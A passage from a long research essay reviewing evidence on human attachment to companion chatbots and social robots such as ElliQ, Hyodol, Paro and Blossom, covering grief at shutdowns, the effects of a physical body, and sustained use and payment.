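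Other research helps to explain who grieves most. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied posts from five Reddit forums about relationships with AI. In a random sample of 500 posts, 50 were about a companion ending or changing, or about the user leaving. People who grieved intensely tended to see their companion as very humanlike. Those who thought a change could be undone got stuck repeatedly trying to fix their companion, while those who had ended things themselves seemed to find more closure. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a forum for people with AI partners, found that coping with updates and loss was one of the forum's six main themes.

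One of the posts quoted by Poonsiriwong and colleagues came from a married father who had role-played as a prince protected by a female knight. He uninstalled the app because he was spending too much time in that world, and then felt empty. He grieved for the knight even though he knew she was "just lines of code".

When the companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023, some users held digital funerals. Jaime Banks studied users' reactions and, according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, found that they moved back and forth between seeing the shutdown as a technology going out of service, as a breakup and as a death. Someone who sees it only as the end of a service may be upset without having felt any tie to the companion.

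### When a robot stops working

In March 2019 some Jibo owners found a new item called Goodbye on the robot's menu. When they chose it, Jibo told them that its servers would soon shut down and that it had enjoyed their time together. *My Jibo Is Dying and It's Breaking My Heart* reports that the servers had already begun to malfunction by then, and that the management appeared to have made no public statement for more than six months. Owners posted videos of the farewell, which Gizmodo's *Failed Robot Toy Jibo Tells Users Goodbye* called "strangely sentimental". *Goodnight, Sweet Bot* reports that a Facebook group where people shared pictures of the robot had more than 600 members. That is a substantial number given that Jibo sold only a few thousand units, although some members may never have owned one.

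Christal White, a Texan, told WHYY that "my heart broke" when she heard the news, although she had begun to find her Jibo a nuisance and was thinking of moving it into the guest bedroom. Distress like hers is not enough to establish a lasting tie, and researchers also need to know whether the person was still seeking the robot out. Some of the distress may also have come from the farewell, a moving speech that someone had written for a robot with an expressive face. Owners might have been less upset by a plain e-mail.

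Aibo owners paid to keep their robot dogs working. After Sony ended repairs of the original dogs in 2014, owners turned to A-Fun, a repair company founded by a former Sony employee, and by early 2015 more than 180 dogs were on its waiting list. Repairs could take months because the only spare parts came from other broken dogs, and the shortage raised the cost, according to TechRadar's *Sony's robotic dogs are dying off, and it's really, really sad*. Some owners described mechanical faults as aching joints.

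The Jakarta Post's *Fido funeral in Japan a send off for robot dogs* (2018) reports that when Sony launched a new, more advanced Aibo that January, the publicity led many owners of the old dogs to look for someone to mend them. This makes the repairs slightly better evidence of a tie to one particular machine. Some owners may have decided that a new dog was too expensive, but others evidently didn't regard it as a replacement for their own. The repaired dogs contained parts from other Aibos, so these owners wanted to keep a particular dog going and didn't mind if it had another dog's motors.

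The funerals that made these owners famous are weaker evidence. A-Fun's staff arranged them, out of respect for the owners' feelings, before taking donated dogs apart. National Geographic's *In Japan, a Buddhist Funeral Service for Robot Dogs* reports that the first, in 2015, was for 17 dogs, and that about 800 dogs had been given funerals by April 2018. Sony sold about 150,000 of the original dogs, according to KPBS (2018), so about one in 190 had received a funeral. Nobody knows how the other owners felt, though many had probably put their dogs away years before.

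Neither robot is evidence of what language models add, because Jibo's conversation was scripted and Aibo could not converse. Yet some owners of each robot grieved for it. The second premise is only that conversation can give people the sense of a relationship, so it can hold even if people also get that sense in other ways. But those other ways also mean that grief for a talking robot would not by itself show that the talking was responsible.

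### Why distress at a loss is hard to interpret

Distress at involuntary separation is one of Ainsworth's criteria, and it is hard to study experimentally because researchers could hardly take away a companion that someone has relied on for two years. When a company does it, users have not chosen the loss or its timing, and they react without a researcher prompting them. De Freitas and colleagues could also compare each forum with itself a month earlier. All this makes it very likely that the updates caused real distress, and that for some users it was distress at losing someone.

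The study had no control group, so it is much less certain how much of the distress came from a bond. People also get angry when a company removes a feature they have paid for, or changes software they use at work. A fair comparison would need posts from a similar forum whose chatbot had not changed, to rule out a general trend, and posts about an ordinary product that had lost a popular feature, to show how much of the reaction was consumer anger. The figures also count posts rather than people, so a few hundred furious users could shift them, as could newcomers who joined the forum to complain. De Freitas told Boles that Reddit users are more likely to be heavy users, and that he expected average users to react too, though less strongly.

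The language people use about a robot is also an unreliable guide to whether they had a bond with it. *Death of a Robot* removed identifying details from tweets that mourned people, animals, robots and other objects, and asked participants to sort them. The participants thought most of the tweets were about humans, which suggests that people mourn robots in much the same words as they mourn each other. But the robots included Kuri, which hardly anyone had owned, and Opportunity, a rover that operated on Mars, so people can write this way about robots they have never encountered.

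Researchers can avoid some of these problems by creating a short relationship and then ending it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports on trials that randomly varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with the user. At the end, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the AI, and they reported substantially more distress at the separation than those who did not say goodbye. People who felt more distress were also more likely to say they would seek companionship from AI in future.

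These results suggest that conversation may be linked to some distress at parting, even when the relationship was created for a study. But on average, people did not say goodbye significantly more often to an AI that sought a relationship than to one that avoided it, partly because they also said goodbye often to the most distant versions. People may often say goodbye out of politeness, as when they thank a cash machine.

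We can't tell from these loss events whether the machine regulated anyone's bodily state, because nobody measured heart rate or stress hormones before and after. There is almost as little evidence about security. De Freitas believes that an AI companion can give people a sense of security that makes them more resilient. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute reports that he distinguishes this secure attachment from a dysfunctional kind, which may develop when a companion responds inconsistently, for example after an abrupt update. That is a reasonable prediction from attachment theory, but we can't test it with forum posts written after a companion has gone.

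### From software to robots

The findings about software apply most directly to robots when they concern the persona. The maker of a robot that runs on a language model can change its manner and memory remotely, so an owner could come home to a robot that looks the same but seems to be someone else. The familiar body might even make the change more disturbing than it was for Replika users, who had no physical reminder of the earlier persona.

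These findings carry over much less well to the question of how many people would form a bond with a robot. Participants in Guingrich and Graziano's study were 34 on average, and Hwang and colleagues' participants were about the same age, whereas a robot such as ElliQ is for older people who may live alone. The biggest reaction De Freitas measured followed the loss of erotic role-play, which a companion robot for older people is unlikely to offer. Chatbot users can also carry their phones everywhere and type in private, while a robot stays in one room, where a spouse or visitor can hear the conversation. People may also lose interest in a robot that mishears them or keeps interrupting, problems that users of text chatbots don't face.

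Some differences favour robots. ElliQ often speaks first, so someone who forgets about it still hears from it, whereas participants in the Replika trial could leave the app closed and mostly did. Many robots come to a household through a care programme, so some of their users are more like people assigned a chatbot than people who sought one out. The 14 out of 65 participants who carried on with Replika may be a better guide to how these users will respond than the devoted users on Reddit, though a robot that greets them every morning could keep more of them.

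The evidence therefore comes separately from software that talks freely and robots that could not. A study could combine the two by giving one group a robot with a language model and another group the same robot with scripted conversation. After several months of follow-up, everyone would choose between their own robot and an unfamiliar one. If the first group used theirs for longer and were more reluctant to exchange it, free conversation would be the likely reason.

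Until then, the best clue comes from the 21 people in Chandra and colleagues' study who felt more attached to a chatbot but denied that the attachment was emotional. Their reasons included the text-only interface and the lack of shared experiences. A robot has a voice and is at least present for things like family dinners. If these people were right about what held them back, studies of text chatbots underestimate how readily people would bond with a robot that converses equally well.

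## What a robot's body adds

A robot avoids the limits of a text-only interface, but so does an app that speaks, and most people already own a phone. The third premise holds only if a robot's body adds something that a speaking app with the same language model lacks.

### Presence, movement and touch

A robot takes up space in the room, so its owner sees it when they come home and the two can look at the same photograph. It can nod, turn towards whoever is speaking, or rise and fall as if breathing. People can stroke it or hold it in their arms.

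Other objects offer some of what a robot's body does. A smart speaker is present but does not move, a robot on a video call moves but is not present, and a soft toy is good to hold but does nothing. Researchers can therefore study what presence, movement and touch each contribute by comparing a robot with different alternatives.

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| A robot in the room and the same robot on live video | Presence, and usually the chance to touch |
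| A robot and a smart speaker that say the same lines | Movement and a lifelike form |
| A furry robot switched on and the same robot switched off | Movement, sound and response to touch |
| A robot that people may touch and one that they may not | Touch |
| A talking robot and a text chatbot | All of these, and the voice as well |

Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019), in *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, asked when a robot is worth using instead of a simpler, cheaper on-screen character. Most social robots do no physical work, so the body can justify its cost only through its effect on people. Both robots and screen characters can smile and gesture, but only a robot can come closer or move away. Khan and Blagrove add that a robot within reach shares a person's immediate surroundings, which makes it easier for both to attend to the same object.

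### Therapy exercises with a robot or a chatbot

*Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test with a language model. For two weeks, 26 university students did daily exercises at home from cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts. Fourteen used Blossom, a small robot with a grey crocheted cover, and 12 used a chatbot. GPT-3.5 wrote the replies for both. In one exercise it helped students look for evidence against a distorted thought, and in the other it helped them identify a problem and ways of coping with it. The exercises were compulsory for the first eight days and optional for the remaining seven.

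Four trained student assistants then rated each response in the transcripts on whether it revealed intimate opinions, judgements or emotions, whether it revealed intimate facts, and whether the student was actively taking part. In a test sample, they agreed about 82% of the time. The figures below are averages for the first and last days.

| Share of a student's responses | Robot, first day | Robot, last day | Chatbot, first day | Chatbot, last day |
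|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly intimate opinions, judgements or emotions | 27% | 42% | 20% | 12% |
| Active engagement | 84% | 90% | 79% | 69% |

The two groups moved in opposite directions on both measures, and the difference between their trends was statistically significant. Their trends in sharing intimate facts did not differ significantly. The robot's advantage was therefore in how much students said about their feelings, which matters more to a relationship than how much they said about events. The result is promising for the third premise, but it comes from 26 people and compares only one day at each end of the study.

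### Voice and body together

*LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2024) describes the set-up in more detail, apparently for the same 26 students plus 12 others who filled in written worksheets. Everyone typed their answers. The chatbot's replies appeared only as text on the screen, while the robot, Blossom, read each reply aloud before the text appeared. Blossom also moved its head slowly up and down while it waited, as if breathing, and tilted it from side to side as it spoke.

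The robot group therefore had a voice, movement and a physical object on the desk, while the chatbot group had none of these. Any of the three could have produced the difference, and a phone app could supply the voice for almost nothing.

The interviews do not separate them either, but they suggest that the voice was not the only attraction. Students said that Blossom's breathing and head tilts made the exercises feel more like a human conversation, and that seeing the robot on the desk reminded them to do the exercises. One called it "like a friend or a pet", while a chatbot user said, "There is nobody there." Students in the robot group were also much less critical of the language model's faults, although both groups used the same model.

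The groups also differed before the first session, when the robot group averaged 66 points on an anxiety scale and the chatbot group 47. Kian and colleagues think the students were nervous about using a robot. If so, some of the later rise in intimacy may just have been nerves wearing off. Alternatively, the robot group may have contained more anxious people, who had more feelings to report as the end of the semester approached. Neither explanation accounts for the decline in the chatbot group.

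More intimate answers did not bring a clear advantage in treatment. General psychological distress fell from 67 to 59 points in the robot group and did not change significantly in the chatbot group, but it fell most, from 64 to 46, among the students with worksheets. Anxiety fell significantly after a session on five of the eight compulsory days with the robot and on two with the chatbot, but the robot group was more anxious to begin with and so had more room to improve. Once the researchers adjusted for anxiety before each session, the robot group's anxiety ended 6.3 points below the worksheet group's and the chatbot group's ended 6.7 points below it, so the robot's body had no detectable benefit on this measure.

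The results also don't support the idea that a robot on the desk keeps people coming back. In the optional week, students used the robot on 2.1 days on average, compared with 3.7 days for the chatbot, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The same laboratory has since tested a newer system built around Blossom. Kian, Ignatova and colleagues (2026) report in *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* that stress and anxiety fell during single sessions with 103 people, and that four others used the robot at home for six weeks. Showing what the robot's body contributed to the fall would require a comparison with another group that heard the same voice from a laptop.

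### When both machines can speak

*Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (Chiang, Laban and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed three laboratory experiments with 26, 27 and 61 participants. Each participant answered personal questions, on subjects such as money, family and health, from a human, the humanoid robot Nao and a Google Nest Mini smart speaker. A hidden operator made both machines ask prepared questions aloud in the same way.

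Software grouped the answers by meaning, with groups such as family relationships or physical fitness. If people had saved some subjects for a particular listener, that listener would have received more of the answers in those groups. No group showed a statistically significant imbalance. By two of the three measures, people also worded their answers similarly for all three listeners, although such measures can give high scores to any two passages on the same subject.

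This conflicts with Kian and colleagues' result less directly than it may seem to. Chiang and colleagues measured the subject and wording of answers, not their intimacy, and a person can discuss her family with three listeners but be frank with only one. The prepared questions also largely determined what people talked about. Perhaps most importantly, each person met the robot only once. In the therapy study, the robot's lead in intimate responses grew from 7 percentage points on the first day to 30 on the last, so a single session might have missed most of the difference.

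An earlier analysis of the same recordings found that the listener did affect how people spoke. They used a higher pitch with Nao, which is the size of a small child, and told both machines less than they told the human. They evidently noticed the robot's body, but it did not change what they chose to talk about.

*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of how robots adapt to their users, describes two more comparisons between a robot and a voice alone. In one, people learned more from a robot tutor in the room than from the same kind of personalised tutoring from a voice. In the other, they did not trust a robot significantly more than a smart speaker. Learning and trust are different from a bond, but the tutoring result is at least evidence that a body can add something to a voice.

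### In the room or on a screen

Far more experiments have compared a robot in the room with a robot or an animated character on a screen. *The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed 33 of them. People found robots more persuasive and viewed them more positively when the robots were in the room than when they appeared on a screen. But people responded to a real robot on a screen in much the same way as to an animated character, so Li attributes the advantage to physical presence rather than to having a body. A company that offers its robot's face as a phone app should not expect the app to have the same effect as the robot.

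*The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* describes one such experiment, in which people moved books with the help of a humanoid that was either beside them or on live video. They greeted and cooperated with it in both cases, but were more likely to carry out an unusual request when it was in the room. Physical presence therefore helps a robot that encourages someone to exercise, but it also gives a company more influence over what the owner buys than it would have through a screen.

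*Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* cites a count of 39 effects from 12 studies that compared robots in the room with robots on video. Of these effects, 79% favoured the robot in the room and 10% favoured the one on video. The count shows how consistently presence helped but doesn't measure the size of the benefit.

Meta-analyses suggest that a robot's body adds a small benefit. *Social robots*, a meta-analysis of learning, found that robots beat virtual teaching tools by 0.20 standard deviations, which means the average pupil taught by a robot would do better than about 58% of pupils taught on a screen. Robots beat no teaching by 0.75 standard deviations, so most of the benefit came from the teaching rather than the robot's body. *Meta-Analyzing the Impacts of Social Robots on Children's Social and Emotional Development* reports an effect of 0.33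 for physical robots and 0.23 for virtual ones. The difference was not statistically significant, and only eight of the 166 results concerned virtual robots, so the estimate for them is very uncertain.

Loneliness is closer to what companion robots are for. In *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026) combined studies of older people without dementia who used a machine that could converse. Loneliness fell by 0.48 standard deviations in four studies of robots and by 0.27 in six studies of voice assistants, chatbots and screen characters. The plausible range for robots, 0.02 to 0.94, includes the whole range for the other machines, so these results don't establish that robots reduce loneliness more. The figures compare people's loneliness before and after using the machines, without a control group, so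 part of the fall may have come from taking part in a study and receiving attention from researchers.

Presence therefore seems to help, usually by a modest amount, but almost all of this evidence comes from machines that could hold only limited conversations. Only one of the 17 studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed used a language model, and the surveys by Li and by Deng and colleagues are older than ChatGPT. Better conversation might make the body less important, because it holds people's interest by itself, or more important, because a nod means more when it accompanies a fitting reply. A body can also make things worse, as it did when Irfan and colleagues' robot smiled at random while people were speaking.

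### Touch and the switched-off seal

Khan and Blagrove cite an experiment in which a physical body increased social presence when people could touch the robot, but made no difference or reduced it when they could not. If that result holds generally, a robot such as ElliQ, which people talk to but have little reason to stroke, may gain less from its body than a furry robot would.

People can stroke Paro, a robot seal, but they can't have a conversation with it. Sensors under its soft fur detect touch, and it responds by lifting its head, moving its flippers and crying like a seal pup. Care homes use it mainly with people who have dementia.

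Wendy Moyle of Griffith University in Australia and her colleagues tested Paro in a cluster-randomised trial, published in 2017, of 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes. They randomly assigned whole homes instead of individual residents so that people in a comparison group would not come across the robot. In the first group of homes, each resident spent 15 minutes with Paro three times a week for ten weeks, without staff leading the session. Residents in the second group had the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and those in the third received their usual care.

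In video recordings, residents looked at the active seal more than the switched-off one and talked more while they had it. Residents with the active seal also showed more pleasure and less agitation than those who received usual care. But the active seal did not improve mood or reduce agitation significantly more than the switched-off one, and a standard agitation questionnaire showed no difference between the three groups.

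Movement and sound evidently held people's attention, but some of the comfort seems to have come from having something soft to hold, which does not require a robot. The trial does not prove that the two seals were equally comforting, and a healthy adult would probably tire of an inactive seal sooner than someone with dementia. Still, a trial of a furry robot should include a furry toy, because if Moyle and her colleagues had compared Paro only with usual care, they might have attributed all of the benefit to its motors.

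Du, Amirhajlou and colleagues (2025) interviewed six people aged 63 to 77 in Germany for *Beyond Companionship*, and the appeal of holding something also came up there. One person contrasted hugging a robotic pet with talking to a phone. Another liked the idea that a relative far away could make the pet touch her gently, so that the robot would pass on a person's affection instead of supplying its own. None of the six had tried such a robot, so their answers are evidence only of what they hoped it would offer.

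Designing a robot to be touched also has a practical drawback, since fur is harder to clean than plastic. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) points out that robots in care homes need surfaces that staff can wipe down to control infection.

### Companions that do not talk

*What Does a Meow Mean?* (Chi, Rébola and Malle, 2026) describes a robot cat in development for older people who live alone. The team started with the cat from Joy for All, a range of inexpensive mechanical pets. In an earlier survey, 179 older adults and 105 carers liked the range's cat and dog best of a dozen animal robots, including Paro and Aibo. Chi and colleagues argue that speech would be "unusual, perhaps disturbing" in a robot cat. Their cat purrs and meows, and its collar has coloured lights and a small display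 for icons.

They then tested how much such a cat could communicate by showing animations of it to 315 people over 65. When participants heard the purr but saw no icon, 88% understood that the cat was enjoying being stroked. With meows alone, only 41% recognised a reminder to take medicine and 20% a reminder to drink. When the cat showed a picture of pills and made no sound, 85% understood the medicine reminder. Animal sounds could convey a strong, simple feeling, but the cat needed pictures to convey information that a talking robot could say in a sentence.

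The Familiar, the furry robot that its makers designed not to speak, also has no screen. Colin Angle unveiled the prototype at a conference in New York in May 2026. According to Banino, its creators include engineers from Disney, Boston Dynamics and iRobot. They say it will learn the routines and moods of the people it lives with. It might nuzzle someone who seems stressed, or come over to someone who has been sitting for hours and invite them to get up.

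Ira Renfrew, one of the company's founders, told Banino that the robot has no screen, feed or notifications because a robot that captured people's attention would only be "a screen in a different shape". This is a good reason to leave out a screen but a weaker one to leave out speech, because a robot could talk briefly and then be quiet. But a voice makes it easier to keep someone occupied, so a company that wants its robot to send people outdoors may be better off without one.

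Renfrew's account of the robot's purpose is harder to reconcile with the rest of the project. He compares the Familiar to an Apple Watch, a tool that helps people live a little better, and says success does not mean making owners "more attached to the machine". But Angle presented it as a machine that can build and sustain human connection. People do not usually bond with a watch, and they can ignore its reminders. The Familiar's invitations to go for a walk will probably work better on owners who are fond of it, so the company needs owners to feel some attachment even if it does not measure success that way.

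### Whether a companion robot should speak

The main argument for keeping a robot silent is that it keeps expectations low, which is also Frédéric Kaplan's argument for Aibo's animal form. A study by Kian and colleagues gives this some recent support. The fluent conversation led students in both the robot and chatbot groups to expect something like a human therapist, and Kian and colleagues report that some were disappointed and frustrated when the model fell short.

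A robot that doesn't speak also avoids many of the faults that spoil conversations with robots. It cannot invent a bus timetable or interrupt someone. If a robot cat purrs at the wrong moment, its owner may see that as normal for a cat, whereas a cheerful reply to bad news seems callous. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend simple, repeatable cues over complex dialogue for older people, partly because homes are noisy and speech recognition is less reliable there.

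Yet a modest appearance may lower expectations even when the robot talks. Blossom looks more like a soft toy than a therapist, and the students who used it forgave faults that annoyed those who used a chatbot. One said that such a cute robot lacked the authority of a licensed therapist. The voice can still clash with the appearance. Another student expected a cartoon voice and was shocked by how deep Blossom's was. But the people Du and colleagues interviewed readily imagined a pet that talked and carried messages from their families, so speech in an animal-like robot may disturb people less than Chi and colleagues fear.

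Advocates of conversation reply that only speech lets people confide and build a shared history. People do tell secrets to dogs, but a dog cannot ask what happened next or bring up a sister's visit a week later. Much of what the students revealed to Blossom came in answer to its questions. One student took its advice to talk to people who cared, and got a best friend's help with problems the student had been putting off. A silent robot might have comforted this student, but it could not have given that advice.

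The point about shared history is less decisive. A robot that learns when its owner comes home and waits by the door has a history with that person, as Kaplan's team intended with Aibo. But a robot that cannot speak can only act on what it has learned. It cannot talk about the past, and its owner cannot easily tell whether it remembers last summer or is behaving as it always has. Students in both the robot and chatbot groups asked for a system that could recall earlier sessions, so people who talk to a machine evidently want it to remember what they said.

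People can therefore bond with a robot that doesn't talk, as Aibo's owners did, but they need conversation for a relationship based on confiding. After a bad day, someone who wants company on the sofa may prefer a silent animal, while someone who wants to talk about the day needs a machine that can answer. These could be separate markets. If so, the Familiar's success would show that a social robot can be viable without conversation, but it wouldn't prove that talking robots will fail.

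### A soft toy and a phone

People who want both touch and conversation may not need a robot. In *Deco*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a phone app that creates a conversational companion based on a cherished object, such as a plush toy. The companion takes its character from the toy, remembers what the owner tells it and appears to have a life of its own. The toy itself needs no added motors or sensors.

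Twenty-five people tried Deco and a personalised companion that existed only on the phone. They rated Deco higher on six measures, including companionship and emotional bond. In another test, 17 people used Deco for a week, and some felt that the companion's activities on the phone had brought the toy to life. The toy may not account for all of these results, because the researchers also designed Deco to seem independent and attentive. A week is also too short for the novelty to wear off.

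A familiar toy has an advantage over a new robot because its owner is already fond of it. Before building the app, Jiang and colleagues interviewed nine people about such objects, including one who had owned hers for about 11 years. Five were attached to their particular object and its history, like the imagined woman who refuses an exact copy of her worn-out robot. One would have accepted a replacement that looked and felt the same. The other three valued the object mainly for a story or person it represented.

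If Deco's results last, the third premise could be true of bodies in general and still be a poor reason to buy a robot. The toy provides presence and touch, and the phone provides the conversation, so a robot's motors would add only movement. In Moyle's trial, switching the seal on made residents pay more attention to it but did not clearly improve their mood. A company selling a talking robot would need to show that movement does more than that for its customers, by comparing the robot with the same voice on a phone beside a soft toy.

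## Whether people keep using and paying for companion robots

The fourth premise is that people keep using conversational robots after the novelty wears off, and that someone pays enough to cover the costs. Most of the evidence is only about use, because people who live with robots in studies and public programmes rarely pay for them.

### Use after the first days

Families can start using a companion robot less within a week. Xu, Kirkorian and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities*, lent a small robot called Misty to ten American families and logged how they used it. Misty told jokes, danced, chatted and helped with three routines: getting ready for school, talking about the school day and planning the next one. Use generally declined after the first days, and use of the jokes and dances dropped quickly. Families kept up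 the routines better, especially the morning one, which already had a fixed time. In a family the researchers considered fairly typical, one child did the morning routine every school day but skipped the talk about school on two days out of five.

Families kept using Misty most where it was useful, which suggests that a robot may need a practical purpose as well as a personality. But the families said the jokes and dances had helped them connect with the robot and get into the habit of using it. These families were unusually willing users. They had helped design Misty's activities, and they received $50 regardless of how much they used it, provided they switched it on for some time on at least three days. Four other families had left the project before the robots arrived.

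A robot that remembers people may hold their interest for longer. Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks gave 46 children aged eight to ten five sessions with a robot over two months. Children stayed interested longer when the robot used its memory of earlier sessions to personalise the next one. However, they saw the robot only about once every 12 days, so they had less chance to tire of it than a child who lives with one.

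Use can also drop for reasons other than boredom. When Cagiltay, White and colleagues put a reading robot in 14 homes for four weeks one summer, holidays, family visits and after-school activities affected how much children used it.

### Keeping a robot without using it

In 2021, 20 families with young children took in a robot for several months as part of a study. The robot helped the children learn to read. Four years later, Zhao and McEwen interviewed 19 of the families for *The robot that stayed* (2025) and found that 18 still had the robot. By then the children were seven to ten years old and had outgrown its lessons. The families said that use dropped sharply after the first year and then stayed low. The robot kept no logs for this study, so nobody can check how much the families used it.

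Many families kept the robot out of affection. Twelve of the 19 described an emotional attachment to it, and 11 valued it as a memento of the child's early years. When the robot's battery ran out in one home, a nine-year-old boy cried, "He's dead! We killed him!" One parent didn't think of the robot as alive but said that throwing it out would feel wrong, like throwing away a gift. About half of the families still used it occasionally for stories or entertainment.

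The study shows that affection for a robot can outlast regular use, so usage figures alone would not reflect some of these attachments. But keeping a robot on a shelf costs a family almost nothing, and few parents would pay $40 a month for a robot they kept only as a memento. If the robot relied on a server, the maker would have to keep paying for the service with no further income from the family.

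Asking people whether they want to return a robot is a harder test. Lee, Yun and Park (2024), in *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots*, gave 41 people a Hyodol, a soft talking doll from South Korea that plays the part of a grandchild. Six returned it within a week. After four months, the other 35 could keep it for free, but 11 gave it back, bringing the total returned to 17 of 41.

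Difficulty of use does not seem to explain the later returns, because people who kept the doll and people who returned it after four months rated it about equally easy to use. Those who kept it averaged 4.6 out of 5 for how much they used and liked it, compared with 2.4 for those who returned it. This Hyodol spoke using more than 10,000 recorded lines, so a version with a language model might have kept more users. Even so, a company that charged for the robot would probably have lost more than 17 users.

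### ElliQ's public customers

New York State's Office for the Aging renewed its partnership for ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot for older people, in 2023, according to Robohub's *Tackling loneliness with ChatGPT and robots* (2023). The office had announced in May 2022 that it would give more than 800 of the robots to residents. By March 2026 it had placed roughly 750 of about 900 units, according to Hoodline (2026), but that figure doesn't show how many are still in use.

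Other public buyers have followed. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) describes 15 programmes in the United States and Canada. Some of the programmes paid for the service, but the older people who used it did not. In March 2026 Washington became the first state to offer ElliQ statewide through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, according to Intuition Robotics' announcement, *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026). The company's *Check your eligibility now* tells applicants that the state covers the full cost.

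These contracts are the best evidence that someone will pay for a conversational robot after trying it, but they are still small. At the list price of $40 a month, 900 robots would bring in $432,000 a year, though New York may pay a different price. In August 2023 the company announced that it had raised another $25 million, and its chief executive, Dor Skuler, told Robohub that the money would pay for growth. The company has other customers, but a renewed contract of this size doesn't show that the business covers its costs.

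ElliQ's users seem to interact with it often. LeadingAge, an association of organisations that serve older people, reports that New York's first participants did so more than 30 times a day, for a total of 23 minutes, six days a week. Hoodline gives a later figure of 37 interactions a day among active users, also over about 23 minutes. These average 37 seconds each, so many must be brief exchanges such as greetings or reminders. Skuler says ElliQ starts about 60% of interactions in general. If that holds for these users, they start about 15 a day themselves.

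An average for active users leaves out anyone who has stopped using the robot. It can rise because people become more interested, but also because the robot speaks more often or the least interested users drop out. Intuition Robotics' *Meet ElliQ* now advertises more than 45 interactions a day, and any of these changes could explain the increase.

Broadbent and colleagues provide better evidence of lasting use. On average, their 173 participants had been registered with ElliQ for more than nine months and had used it for about seven. Individuals used it on between 18% and 100% of days. This is a good record for a home robot, but the figures probably overstate typical use, because the survey went only to people with at least 30 days of use, and those who answered had used the robot on more days than those who didn't.

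### What the 95% means

The best-known claim about ElliQ is that it reduced loneliness by 95%. Greg Olsen, the acting director of New York's Office for the Aging, made this claim in WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* (2023). Fortune (2023) describes the same result as 95% of users reporting less loneliness, which would be true even if they felt only slightly less lonely. Broadbent and colleagues trace the figure to 107 people who had lived with ElliQ for at least 30 days, so it excludes people who gave up sooner.

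In a survey by ElliQ's manufacturer, the share of users who improved depended on what counted as an improvement. Intuition Robotics' *The Results Are In* (2023) reported that ElliQ reduced loneliness for 95.9% of 173 respondents. Broadbent and colleagues' paper, which also covers 173 respondents out of 278 people asked, gives a figure of 80%, counting only those who agreed or strongly agreed that the robot's company made them feel less lonely. The higher figure may include people who gave a milder answer. On a separate question about quality of life, including those who answered "somewhat better" raised the share who had improved from 74% to 90%.

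ElliQ also asked the survey questions itself. Older people who thought of it as a friend could easily have rated it more kindly because it was the one asking, as people did with Reeves and Nass's computers, especially if they thought they might lose the robot by rating it poorly.

The survey had no control group. People often ask for help when they feel especially lonely, and some would have felt better a few months later without a robot. Others may have benefited from the programme staff who visited or telephoned. In *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics’ ElliQ provides companionship* (Demaitre, 2024), Elizabeth Broadbent said that the company had mainly run the study itself and that the next step was a randomised trial. The article mentions "randomized controls", but the paper, which Skuler co-wrote, describes none.

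Researchers have registered a suitable trial. Veeva's *Effects of a proactive social robot for older adults in reducing loneliness* describes a plan to randomly assign older people who live alone to receive ElliQ or join a waiting list. Comparing the groups would account for people who become less lonely anyway, but not for the pleasure of getting a new device and some attention.

### Hyodol in South Korea

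Hyodol has reached many more homes than ElliQ has in New York. By 2024 local authorities and other organisations had distributed more than 10,000 of the dolls to older South Koreans on low incomes who lived alone. The doll reminds people to eat and take their medicine, plays songs and quizzes, and sends information to relatives or welfare centres.

*Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) followed 278 users with an average age of 81 for about six months. Their average score on a 15-point depression scale fell from 6.7 to 5.1, and the number at high risk of depression fell from 92 to 51. Loneliness fell less, from 44.0 to 41.3 on a scale from 20 to 80.

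This study had no control group either, and besides the doll, all participants had home care visits and agreed to remote mental health care, which included video interviews and counselling. The researchers took the first measurements between December and March and the second between July and November, so better weather could also account for some of the change. Neither depression nor loneliness changed significantly among 14 people whom clinicians diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms, though that group is too small to rule out a benefit.

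People who most often started a free chat with Hyodol improved by 4.7 points on the depression scale, compared with 1.0 point for those who did so least. No other kind of use, such as touching the doll or playing its songs, was significantly linked to improvement. But the highest and lowest groups had only about 20 people each, and people whose mood is improving may feel more like talking.

A newer Hyodol runs on a ChatGPT model. *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* (Lee, Baek and Park, 2026) analysed eight months of conversations between this version and 12 people. They averaged 4.5 exchanges a day each, but one 57-year-old man accounted for more than a third of the total. Without him, the average falls to about three. The researchers had selected only people who used the doll regularly, so the study shows that some people keep talking to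 such a robot for months, but not what share of owners do.

The wider evidence on loneliness is mixed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom had an AI care robot. Loneliness, isolation and depression improved more in that half than in the other. The review also includes an analysis of Hyodol users in which some groups became less lonely and depressed, but the changes were not statistically significant.

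### Moxie and the robots of 2026

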